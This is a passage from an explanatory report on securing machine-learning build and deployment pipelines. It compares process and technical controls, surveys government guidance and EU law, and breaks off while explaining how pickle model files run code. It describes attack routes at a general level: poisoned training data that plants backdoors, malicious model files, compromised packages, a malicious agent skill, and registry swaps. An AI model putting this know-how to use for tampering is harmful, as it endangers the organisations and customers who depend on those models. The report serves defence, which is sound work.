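# Secure build and deployment pipelines for machine-learning systems: process controls and technical controls

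## What is a machine-learning pipeline, and where can it be tampered with?

A machine-learning pipeline is the sequence of steps, mostly automated, that turns code, data and existing models into a model in service. Each step takes in and produces files, such as code packages, datasets, model files and settings. Engineers call any such file or bundle of files an artifact. Few teams make all the artifacts they use. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) notes that the team that trains a large general-purpose model is generally not the team that puts it into production. The model often passes between them through a public hub, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face, the dominant hub, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

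*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), uses a distinction from the programmer Russ Cox. An attack is deliberate tampering with software before delivery, while a vulnerability is usually an honest mistake that someone can exploit afterwards. Teams guard against both with process controls, which work only if people follow a procedure, and technical controls, which software or hardware enforces.

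### One model from download to service

Suppose a company wants a language model to draft replies to customer support requests. Its engineers download Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, meaning that the publisher lets anyone download the weights (the numbers learned in training). They fine-tune the model by continuing its training briefly on a few thousand past requests and replies. Then they convert the result to a smaller file and run it on a rented server.

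People can do all of this outside a research laboratory. The documentation from Qwen, the model's publisher, gives one command for converting the model to the GGUF file format and another for quantizing it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. The guide *quantizing models* for llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs GGUF files, covers the whole process in five steps: download, install packages, convert, quantize and run.

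The five steps include no explicit check of a digest or a signature. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key or identity vouched for a certain digest. If the team has a digest from a trustworthy source, it can recompute the digest after the download and compare the two to see whether the file changed on the way. A signature also lets the team check whose key or identity vouched for the file.

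The engineers keep these commands as scripts in a repository, which records each change. When they approve a change, an automated build service, usually called a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) service, starts a job on a machine called a runner. The team packs the system libraries, Python and the training framework into a container image, from which every runner can start the same software environment. The job also needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let it read the support data, publish a model file and update the server.

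| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the code | Scripts, settings, changes from staff | An approved version of the source | A script, a filter rule, a build setting |
| Install packages | Python packages, drivers, a base image | A container image | Any package, including those the team never chose by name |
| Fetch the base model | Weights, tokenizer, configuration, sometimes code | A local copy | The weights, the code that loads them, or the name the team searches for |
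| Prepare the data | Past requests and replies, labels | A training set and a test set | Examples, labels, the cleaning program |
| Fine-tune | All of the above, on a runner with graphics processors | New weights | The running job or its saved intermediate weights |
| Convert and quantize | New weights, a converter | A smaller model file | The converter, or the settings packed beside the weights |
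| Test and register | Model file, test set | An approved version in the model registry | The test script, the scores, or the file after approval |
| Serve | Registered file, serving software, routing rules | Replies to customers | The server program, its settings, the version that receives traffic |

### Where an attacker gets in

Source code is the most familiar target. The industry specification SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) lists a known attack for most points in the supply chain. In one, an attacker broke into the server that held the PHP programming language's source code and inserted two malicious changes. In another, a contractor with legitimate access to the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap pushed a change that redirected funds to the contractor.

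Software packages give attackers many more places to tamper with a pipeline. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects in production use. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies, the total was 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A small team uses only part of such a stack, but it will not read even that part. In 2022, a compromised dependency of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, exposed users' SSH keys, which give access to remote machines. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) lists this among the field's real incidents. Malicious package code can also look harmless while targeting the model itself, as Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) describe in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*.

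The base model can be malicious in several ways. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when a user loads the model. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code of this kind. An attacker may also alter the model's weights. In one demonstration that Chaudhuri and colleagues cite, researchers altered a popular model so that it spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. Finally, an attacker may gain control of a genuine account. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens, each of which could possibly be used to upload a model in someone else's name.

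A customer could tamper with the support data, because anyone who can write to the help desk can put text into the next training set. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-sealed by agencies from seven other countries, describes the most awkward outcome, a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. Accidents at this step can look much like attacks. For example, a labelling program may have a bug, or an outside supplier may change how it cleans its data without announcing a new version.

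The runner that does the fine-tuning holds the data, the base model and the credentials together. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted software on the company's build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build, so a review of the stored source code would not have found it. Documented equivalents in machine learning are rare. Meiklejohn and colleagues give one example, citing press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had dismissed an intern for interfering with a training process. The build service around the runner is arguably a more valuable target, because a single CI/CD system may build the container images, publish the packages, export the models and update the servers. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a compromised CI/CD system can issue valid signatures for malicious output, since the legitimate system did produce it.

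Conversion is easy to overlook because the small file usually keeps the name of the large one. Cesarano and Monperrus cite evidence that the lost precision causes measurable losses on tasks that need exact numerical reasoning. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was too slight to cause wrong predictions, but that is no longer a safe assumption. A team that tests only the large file therefore does not know how the small one behaves. Attackers have also taken an interest in converters, including services meant to help users move to safer formats.

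Attackers can also tamper with parts of the bundle other than the weights. The tokenizer splits text into the units that the model reads, and a manipulated one can change how dangerous strings reach the model. An adapter, a small add-on file from fine-tuning, can change the model's behaviour without changing the base weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists both. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes a related attack in which someone pairs a benign model with a modified wrapper and metadata, then re-uploads them together. A signature that covers only the weights would not detect such changes.

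After the build, the finished file is stored in a registry, and anyone who can write to the registry can bypass every earlier step. At Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the storage area from which users downloaded directly. The last stage is serving, where a program called an inference server feeds requests to the model. If the server doesn't require a login, strangers can use the costly processors, copy the model or poison it, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026). A subtler attack is to change the routing rules, which can send customers to a different model version without altering any model file.

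### How a model differs from ordinary software

Much of this description is borrowed from ordinary software pipelines. Meiklejohn and colleagues match training code to source code, training data roughly to a subset of the dependencies, training to the build, and the trained model to the finished program. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude from a similar comparison that existing protections can be extended without starting from scratch. Cesarano and Monperrus, however, argue that the established integrity mechanisms "do not transfer" to AI systems.

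The dispute is mainly about trained weights. Cesarano and Monperrus themselves distinguish trained artifacts from symbolic ones, such as scripts, container images and prompt templates. The familiar methods work on symbolic artifacts because people can read them, compare versions or regenerate them from source. Most of the entries in the support example's table are symbolic. The same methods have trouble with weights for three reasons.

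Much of a model's behaviour comes from data. A fine-tuning script may be a hundred lines long, and it is the same whether the model learns from honest replies or planted ones, so reviewing the script reveals very little about what the model will do. Reviewing the data instead is a poor substitute. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that datasets are large and change often, that a human check after every transformation may be infeasible, and that tools for tracking dataset versions lag behind those for code. Cleaning or copying can change a dataset without changing its version number.

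The output is also unreadable. Qwen3-8B has roughly eight billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. When a programmer changes a program, a colleague can read the altered lines, but fine-tuning a whole model may change nearly all of its weights, and no single weight means anything to a reader. Specialists can often work out what a compiled program does by taking it apart. With a model, they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a single untested input may be enough to trigger a backdoor. The file's size also leaves room for an attacker to hide pieces of malware where antivirus software may not look.

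Finally, training is expensive, and repeating it often produces different bytes. An independent party can sometimes check a suspect compiled program by rebuilding it from source on a clean machine and comparing digests. With a trained model, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because processors may schedule the work in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors. Quantization can also vary without tampering, as *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes. Recovery is harder too, because a software firm that finds an intruder on its build machine can rebuild its products, while a model developer may have to retrain, at great expense if the model is large. Because of this expense, many training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a job that is already running, which gives an attacker another way in.

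### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security practitioners usually group what they protect under confidentiality, integrity and availability. SLSA defines integrity as protection against tampering or unauthorized modification at any stage of the software's life. Every row of the table describes a threat to integrity.

Confidentiality means keeping data, weights and credentials from people who have no right to them. For the support model, these could leak from the data store, the runner, the registry or the server. The base weights are public, but the fine-tuned ones may retain customers' details. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model or work out whether a particular record was used to train it. Signatures don't protect confidentiality, because a stolen copy of the model still passes verification.

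This literature uses "availability" in two senses. In SLSA, it means that a package can still be built and maintained in future and that its history is available to investigators. SLSA's example of a failure is mimemagic, whose producer withdrew it without warning. Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, applies the term to the model in use, and defines an availability breakdown as disruption of timely and reliable access to that model. The support team risks losing the first kind of availability when it fetches packages and the base model, and the second when a stranger ties up its server.

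"Integrity" also changes meaning, and this difference matters more. Vassilev defines an integrity violation as an attack that causes incorrect model output, so a model can be intact in SLSA's sense and still violated in his. For example, a customer might slip poisoned requests into the support data and give the model a backdoor. The model would still pass every check, because the engineers are honest, the runner is clean, the signature is valid, and the digest in the registry matches the file on the server.

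The builders of these controls acknowledge this limit. SLSA does not cover code quality and is not meant to stop a producer who sets out to make malicious software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that digests and signatures verify a file only against its source, so they miss changes made before publication. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose signing models and recording the signatures in a public log, based on the logs used for website certificates. An entry in a certificate log does not prove that the certificate is good, but it lets a website's owner notice a certificate that nobody there requested. Similarly, a log of model signatures would let Qwen notice a model signed in its name that it never released. Testing is still needed to determine whether the released model gives customers sound answers.

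## What is the difference between a process control and a technical control, and which do guidance and law ask for?

Reviewing a change and revoking a leaked key are process controls, because they depend on people. A check that stops a server from loading a model whose signature fails verification is a technical control. A company policy can describe both kinds in the same words. For example, "We verify every model before use" may mean that a program checks each file, or only that engineers know they are supposed to check it.

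To tell a process control from a technical control, it helps to ask what happens if a tired or hurried person skips the step, and who can switch the control off.

Suppose the support team's checklist requires engineers to compare the digest of the downloaded Qwen3-8B files with a published one. The checklist is a process control because it depends on engineers remembering to follow it. If an engineer forgets, the fine-tuning job still runs, and the logs don't show that the comparison was skipped. If the team moves the comparison into the download script, which stops with an error when the digests differ, it becomes a technical control and no longer depends on anyone's memory.

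A technical control is still only as strong as the limits on who can remove it. Any engineer who can edit the script can delete the comparison, and a false alarm just before a deadline gives them a reason to. If the repository accepts changes to the script only after a colleague approves them, removal takes two people. But an administrator can turn that rule off alone, and so can an attacker who takes over the administrator's account. Every technical control has someone who can turn it off. A team needs to know who these people are, how many of them have to act together, and whether anyone else would notice.

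A machine can also run a check without enforcing it. If the download script prints a warning and carries on, an engineer has to read the log and stop the job, so the warning is in practice a process control. Alarms also depend on a person to respond. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024; NIST SP 800-218A) recommends monitoring tools that raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold.

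A control fails closed if it blocks the action when a check fails or cannot finish. If the script fetches the published digest from a website and skips the comparison when the site is down, an attacker who can replace the model file only has to block the site as well to get the file accepted.

### Controls that mix the two

Many controls in daily use combine a human decision with software that requires it. For example, a code repository may block a change until a second person approves it. The software can confirm that the approval came from another account, but not that the account's owner read the change. An administrator can also relax the rule for an urgent repair and forget to restore it.

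Some guidance explicitly asks for both process and technical controls. Booth and colleagues list a task in which a software design is reviewed by a qualified person who took no part in it and by automated processes in the team's tools. For model weights, they mention multi-party authorization, where a system acts only after several people agree. The European standards body ETSI sets a similar requirement for models in use in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A company that relies on human oversight to control a risk must also build and maintain technical measures that support the oversight.

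For the support model, such a measure might be a screen that holds each drafted reply until an employee clicks to release it. After two hundred good drafts in a row, though, the employee may click without reading. Random spot checks by a supervisor, which are a process control, would reveal this.

### Six pairs compared

The support team could protect each of the following points with a procedure, a machine-enforced rule, or the two together.

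| Process control | What it catches and misses | Technical control | What it catches and misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review changes: a colleague reads each change to the code | Catches a change that makes no sense for the project. Misses subtle errors and anything that nobody sends for review. | Branch protection: the repository rejects a change without a recorded approval | Catches unreviewed changes. Misses an approval that someone gave without reading. |
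| Rotate keys: staff replace credentials on a schedule or after a leak | Catches old keys in systems that cannot issue short-lived ones. Misses forgotten keys and unnoticed leaks. | Keys that expire in minutes | Stops later use of a stolen key. Misses a thief who acts at once, or who controls the runner that requests new keys. |
| Approve the model: someone weighs the test results against the intended use | Catches a model that scores well but suits the job badly. Misses a file that changes after approval. | Serving refuses unapproved digests | Catches a swapped file. Misses any fault in the approved one. |
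| Look into a package before updating it | Catches an abandoned project or a suspicious change of owner. Misses malicious code in an ordinary-looking release. | The build accepts only pinned digests | Catches a file that changes under the same name. Misses malicious code that was there when the team pinned it. |
| Choose models from publishers the team trusts | Catches copycat accounts and undocumented models. Misses a genuine account under an attacker's control. | The loader refuses file formats that can run code | Catches code that would run on loading. Misses a backdoor in the weights. |
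| Tell staff to keep customer data off their laptops | Covers routes that nobody has blocked, such as photographing a screen. Misses carelessness and theft. | A separate training environment that blocks copying | Catches most copying, deliberate or not. Misses people and programs with legitimate access. |

For keys, the technical control can replace most of the procedure. A thief may be able to use a stolen key for up to three months if the team rotates its keys every 90 days, but for no more than 15 minutes if each key expires after that time. The leaked Hugging Face tokens would have been far less useful to an attacker if they had expired soon after their owners used them. Staff still have to find and replace the keys in older systems that cannot issue short-lived ones.

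Model approval is different because neither control can substitute for the other. Suppose a manager approves a version on Tuesday, and on Wednesday someone with write access to the registry replaces the file. The approval record stays in place, but customers get the wrong model. A server that compares digests would reject the replacement, but it needs a list of approved digests, and it will load a harmful model if that model's digest is on the list. Anyone who can write to the list can in effect approve a model, regardless of the company's approval procedure.

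A technical control can also do harm if nobody maintains it. Pinning blocks security fixes as well as packages an attacker has altered, so someone needs time to review newer versions and decide when to adopt them.

### Why keep procedures at all?

A team might hope to replace every procedure with a technical control, since machines don't get tired. Booth and colleagues partly support this, writing that automated tools should ideally perform "the vast majority of the work" of securing model development and citing the scale of AI models as a reason.

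Another reason is that the people who build these systems may lack the security skills a procedure depends on. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, an August 2025 white paper from a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), notes that data scientists and machine-learning engineers drive many improvements in AI but, on average, know much less about security than traditional software developers. They may never have learned to spot a suspicious package, for example.

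The white paper also describes continuous training, in which new data can automatically trigger data preparation, retraining, validation and redeployment. No one is there to follow a checklist, so if the team wants a person to review each new version, the pipeline has to stop until the review is done.

Procedures can catch threats that software misses, because software applies only the rules that someone wrote. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand edition of an eight-country guide, cites 2025 research showing that people continued to upload malicious model files to popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. Scanners can still miss new ways of hiding malware. An engineer who wonders why an unknown account is offering a famous model may stop a file that the scanner passed. ETSI recommends that organisations encourage employees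 to report possible security risks, which helps against threats that no existing rule covers.

People are also better at judging data in context. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider having a person examine the training data. In the support example, a filter can remove duplicate messages, but it may take an employee who knows the customers to see that forty differently worded messages recommending the same refund website probably came from one person.

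Exceptions also need human judgement. Software could block every poorly documented model, but sometimes a company has no other supplier, so ETSI allows operators to use such a model if they justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other protections. They must also share this documentation with the model's users. A person has to decide whether the justification is adequate, because software can only check that it exists.

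The decision to stop using a model is perhaps the hardest to automate. Booth and colleagues recommend that organisations set criteria for withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version. They also suggest being ready to stop using the model at any time and continue by other means. At the support company, employees might have to write the replies themselves for a week. Someone has to weigh the cost of that week against a risk that may still be unclear.

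Procedures for exceptions create security risks of their own. Suppose the service that stores the approved digests fails and the server, as intended, refuses to load any model. Without an agreed emergency procedure, the engineer on duty may disable the check to restore service and leave it disabled. But an attacker can exploit such a procedure by posing as the engineer and asking for the override. The team can reduce this risk by having the software require a second person's approval, record the override and end it after a few hours.

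On balance, it makes sense for people to make the decisions that need judgement and for machines to enforce them. In line with this, Booth and colleagues recommend relying mainly on automation for continuing scans and tests, and suggest requiring a person's approval for security checks beyond a set level of risk. But automation repeats a wrong rule in every build, so they also recommend that organisations verify the security of the tools themselves, more often where the risk is higher.

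### What the official guidance asks for

Government guidance on this subject has accumulated quickly. In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and several international partners, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). In July 2024 Booth and colleagues published advice that covers development but not deployment or operation. In May 2025 the US agencies and their partners added an information sheet on data security. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, operators of critical infrastructure and others to apply it.

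ETSI adopted its standard on 8 December 2025. It builds on the 2023 guidelines and a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published the eight-country guide in October 2025, and Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes the March 2026 edition as a revision and expansion. The NSA is one of the agencies behind the guide.

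NIST has also been revising the general software framework that Booth and colleagues adapted for AI. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft published on 17 December 2025, adds one practice on continuous improvement and another on reliable updates. For reliable updates, NIST prefers that customers control when they receive an update. NIST planned to finish the revision by the end of March 2026, but its web page *Secure Software Development Framework*, last updated on 13 April 2026, still presented version 1.1 as the final one.

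NIST describes the practices in this framework as "outcome-based", meaning they state a result and leave the method open. For example, Booth and colleagues ask organisations to protect training data from unauthorised access and modification. One company might issue a written policy and another might block access in software, and both could claim to follow the guidance. To know which kind of control it is buying, a customer has to ask what happens when someone skips the step and who can switch the control off.

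The three most detailed documents differ in how strongly they recommend or require each kind of control. The priorities in the table are those Booth and colleagues suggest, and "required" means that ETSI uses the word "shall".

| Demand | Kind of control | Booth and colleagues | ETSI | NCSC-NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train staff in AI security | Process | High priority | Required | Recommended |
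| Check suppliers | Process | Medium priority for telling them the security requirements | Required, as due diligence | Recommended, with security terms in contracts |
| Have people review work or output | Mixed | High priority: an independent person and automated checks | Oversight recommended, with technical support required where it controls a risk | Recommended for data before training |
| Separate environments | Technical | High priority | Required, with technical enforcement | Isolated systems for testing outside data |
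| Use digests or signatures | Technical, if software refuses a mismatch | Medium priority for publishing them, high for checking acquired models | Developers must publish digests | Recommended for data, models and software |
| Use file formats that cannot run code | Technical, if the loader refuses other formats | Low priority, as a suggestion | Not mentioned | Recommended where possible |

ETSI's standard mostly requires procedures. Of its 72 provisions, 49 use "shall", and most of these 49 require training, assessments, plans, documents or communication. Perhaps ten require something a machine has to do, such as logging what users do or limiting attacks through a programming interface. Only two explicitly require the measure to be technical. One covers support for human oversight, and the other requires separate environments for development and fine-tuning, "backed by technical controls",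 so that private training data stays inside them.

For model weights, Booth and colleagues go furthest towards technical control. They recommend permitting only indirect access, which could mean that staff can send requests to a running model but cannot open its file. They also ask developers to consider preventing all human access to the weights. If a developer managed this, protection would not depend on employees remembering a rule, although someone would still administer the system that enforces it. The support team would find such a control awkward because its engineers convert and inspect model files. A developer whose unreleased weights were very expensive to train has better reasons to accept the inconvenience.

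The documents differ in how strongly they recommend safer file formats. Booth and colleagues give low priority to the task that mentions these formats, and only ask developers to consider them. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to use non-executable formats and safe loading settings where possible, because these rarely have significant downsides. NCSC-NZ's advice is more convincing, because researchers have found many malicious pickle files and the change takes little effort. The agencies also tell organisations to enforce controls at the hardware level by accepting only signed drivers and firmware and by turning on verified boot, in which a computer checks its start-up software before running it.

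ETSI requires developers to publish digests so that others can verify a model's components. NCSC-NZ recommends a registry of versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. Neither requires the serving software to refuse a model whose digest is wrong or missing from the registry, so a company could publish digests, maintain a registry and still serve an unapproved file.

OpenSSF focuses more on the pipeline itself. Its white paper describes automated tests and policy enforcement at every stage of development, and extends existing open-source tools to machine learning. These tools include SLSA for build security, Sigstore for signing, and Scorecard for checking how well a project follows security practices. Open-source projects can adopt them without buying a product, but a volunteer still has to configure them and decide what counts as a failure.

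### What binds in law

None of these documents binds a private company by itself. Booth and colleagues' guidance is voluntary outside government. It originated in an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The eight agencies let each organisation choose its measures based on its own risk assessment.

ETSI's "shall" marks what a company must do to claim that it meets the standard, not a legal duty. The dates in the standard apply to national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian edition, took effect on 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists no EU directive or regulation as its basis.

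Contracts can make voluntary guidance binding. Booth and colleagues suggest that a buyer and its suppliers agree on who is responsible for each practice and how that party will attest to having done it. NCSC-NZ recommends writing security requirements and audit rights into contracts. For many smaller companies, a large customer's contract may matter sooner than any AI law.

Two European Union regulations create direct duties. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Their duties start at different times, and as of December 2026 several of the most relevant ones do not yet apply.

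| Date | Law | What begins to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models, including cybersecurity for those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | The European Commission's power to fine providers of these models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act | Compliance deadline for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 |
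| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | The main duties on product security |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

Article 55 of the AI Act already applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not specify how much of this protection must be technical.

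The rules for high-risk systems are more specific. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or performance. Where appropriate, providers must include technical measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system with written policies and procedures. The law will therefore require both technical and process controls. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to the dates in the table, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

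Reporting is the only Cyber Resilience Act duty that manufacturers already face. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty is a process control because an employee has to recognise what the attack means and send the report, even if monitoring software detects it. From December 2027, products must also protect their programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and manufacturers must check the outside components they use and keep a machine-readable list of at least the direct dependencies.

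The support team probably falls outside most of these rules. Drafting replies to customers is not normally a high-risk use, fine-tuning a small open-weight model takes far less computation than the systemic-risk threshold, and a company that runs the model only for its own staff is not selling a product. But the support requests contain personal data, and if the company is subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it has had to protect such data since 2018 with "appropriate technical and organisational measures". It must decide which combination of measures is appropriate to the risk and be able to show that it did so.

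## What should be checked before packages, data and existing models enter the build?

The support team's build takes in outside packages, past customer requests and the Qwen3-8B model files. Before accepting any of these, the team must check that each file is the one it expected and that it is safe to use. The team can use a digest to check that a file is the expected one, but not that it is safe.

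### How a build chooses its packages

A Python project lists the packages it needs in a text file. Suppose the file accepts any version of an imaginary package, textclean, from 2.1 up to 3.0. The installer picks the newest version in that range on the day of the build. If an attacker gains the right to publish textclean, as attackers did with LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, a malicious version 2.9 can enter the next day's build even though the team has not changed its code. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that most declared dependencies use ranges that accept new releases automatically.

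| How the team names textclean | What this stops | What still gets in |
|---|---|---|
| A range of versions | Releases outside the range | Any new release inside it |
| An exact version, such as 2.4.1 | New releases of textclean | A different file under the same number, and new releases of the packages that textclean itself needs |
| An exact version and a digest | Any change to that file | Malicious code that the file already contained |
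| A lock file with digests for every package | Any change to any listed package | Malicious code that was there when the team created the lock file |

A lock file is a complete list of the packages that a build installs, direct and indirect, with their exact versions and usually their digests. A tool generates the file because maintaining it by hand would be impractical. In the stack of 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, indirect dependencies added nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. If the lock file gives a digest for any package, pip, Python's standard installer, requires one for every package and stops the installation if any digest is missing or wrong.

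*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that is possible without a lock file. Researchers at SafeDep, a security company, demonstrated it in January 2026 using a skill, a bundle of instructions and scripts for an AI agent. A script in the skill named a package without giving a version. When a reviewer examined the skill, the package was harmless or did not exist yet, so even a careful reviewer would have found nothing malicious. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the next run would install it without any change to the skill's own files. Using a lock file prevents this attack and takes almost no effort, and no tool can lock a package that does not exist.

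Lock files cover less of a machine-learning system than of an ordinary program. They usually leave out graphics drivers, which the program loads only when it runs. They also don't record which model files belong together. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an adapter, which needs the exact base model it was trained on, although no package manager enforces the pairing. If the support team stores its fine-tuning as an adapter, it should record the digest of the Qwen3-8B weights with the adapter. A team that calls a model through a provider's interface may have nothing to pin, since the provider can replace the model and stop serving the old one.

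### Mirrors and waiting periods

An internal mirror is a server on which a company keeps its own copies of packages. If runners can fetch packages only from the mirror, the build keeps working after an author withdraws a package, and a mistyped name produces an error instead of installing a stranger's code. Blocking other sources matters as much as having the mirror. In the PyTorch incident of 2022, an attacker registered a package on PyPI, the public store of Python packages, under the same name as one that PyTorch kept on its own server. Installers that checked both places preferred the PyPI copy. A mirror also gives little protection against malware if it fetches any package that a build requests, because nobody has approved those packages.

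A team can also refuse new releases until they are a few days old, in the hope that someone else finds any malware first. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a compromised account to publish versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, that installed a remote-control program on victims' computers. Projects that update quickly are the most exposed to such a release. In an earlier study cited by Tanaka and colleagues, 56% of the schedules projects had set in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, were daily.

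Waiting periods began as protection against broken builds. Renovate, another update tool, introduced one in 2019 because authors could withdraw a JavaScript package within 72 hours of releasing it. Security became the main reason in 2025 and 2026, when Dependabot and several package managers, including npm and uv, added the feature. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted its waiting period by the end of April 2026. Most general delays were set to seven days. None of these projects had dropped the feature entirely, which suggests that maintainers find it tolerable. The study did not measure how many malicious releases the delay kept out.

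One project in their sample had misspelled the setting, so Dependabot applied no delay even though the configuration file appeared to contain a four-day one. A team can catch this kind of mistake by checking that the tool holds back a release published that morning.

The delay helps only if someone finds the malware before the delay ends. A seven-day wait would not have kept out the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool on most Linux systems, because no one reported it until March 2024, about five weeks after the first release that contained it.

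Waiting also delays security fixes. According to Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits*, a tutorial updated in October 2026, AI-assisted analysis has made it easier to turn a published fix into a working attack, so attacks now come within hours of the fix, and sometimes before it. A team that waits seven days for every release could spend most of that week running software with a publicly known flaw.

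Security fixes are usually exempt from the delay. Dependabot, for example, delays only routine updates. The exemption should depend on an independent advisory that names the flaw and the fixed version, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in the release notes of a malicious package. A fix released without an advisory will still be delayed. The support team can easily accept a week's delay for the packages that clean its training data. The delay is riskier for a server that takes requests from strangers, so someone should check new advisories for its packages every day.

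### Fixing a dataset in place

Some large datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, which developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and many other models, contains about five billion links to pictures, each with a caption. Each team has to download the pictures itself. Website owners delete, replace and resize pictures, so two teams with identical lists can train on different ones.

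An attacker can exploit the time between someone compiling the list and a team downloading from it. If a listed website's domain name has lapsed, anyone can buy it and serve new pictures from the old addresses. Research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which Cesarano and Monperrus cite, showed that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical for about $60.

If the people who compile the list also publish a digest for every picture, a team can discard each download that doesn't match. This stops the attack on lapsed domains, but it also discards harmless pictures that their owners have recompressed. A snapshot avoids this loss by keeping the data itself. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS let a team save the state of a dataset under a fixed reference, as a code repository does for a program. The team can then point the training job to that reference instead of "the latest export". Snapshots take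 up storage, and copyright may prevent the team from sharing its copy of web pictures.

The support team's data comes from its own help desk, but it can still change unexpectedly. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the meaning of a field may change in the source system, and that a changed routing rule can alter which records reach the training set even when the source and the training code stay the same. The team should save the export settings, time and source with each snapshot. Without them, it can see that two snapshots differ but not why.

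A digest cannot reveal that someone poisoned the data before the team recorded it. If forty messages recommending a fraudulent refund website arrive on Monday and the team takes its snapshot on Tuesday, the snapshot will include them and its digest will match at every later check. Digests cannot detect illegal content either. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and a digest for each picture would have confirmed only that the files were unchanged.

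Snapshots make it easier to look for poisoning. The team can compare Tuesday's snapshot with last month's and read what is new, starting with messages that come from recently opened accounts or contain links that never appeared before. If it discovers the forty messages in June, it can find every training run that used them. But a customer who has a right to have personal data deleted has that right over the snapshots too, so the team needs a way to remove a record and document the removal.

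### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch has long used it for models. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out. The interpreter keeps the data it is working on in a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, which runs roughly as follows.

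1. The user asks the framework to load the model. The framework finds the pickle instructions in the file and starts the interpreter.
2. An import instruction gives the name of a Python function or class. The interpreter fetches it and puts it on the stack.
3. Further instructions put values on the stack, to serve as the function's arguments.
4. A call instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function, and puts the result back.
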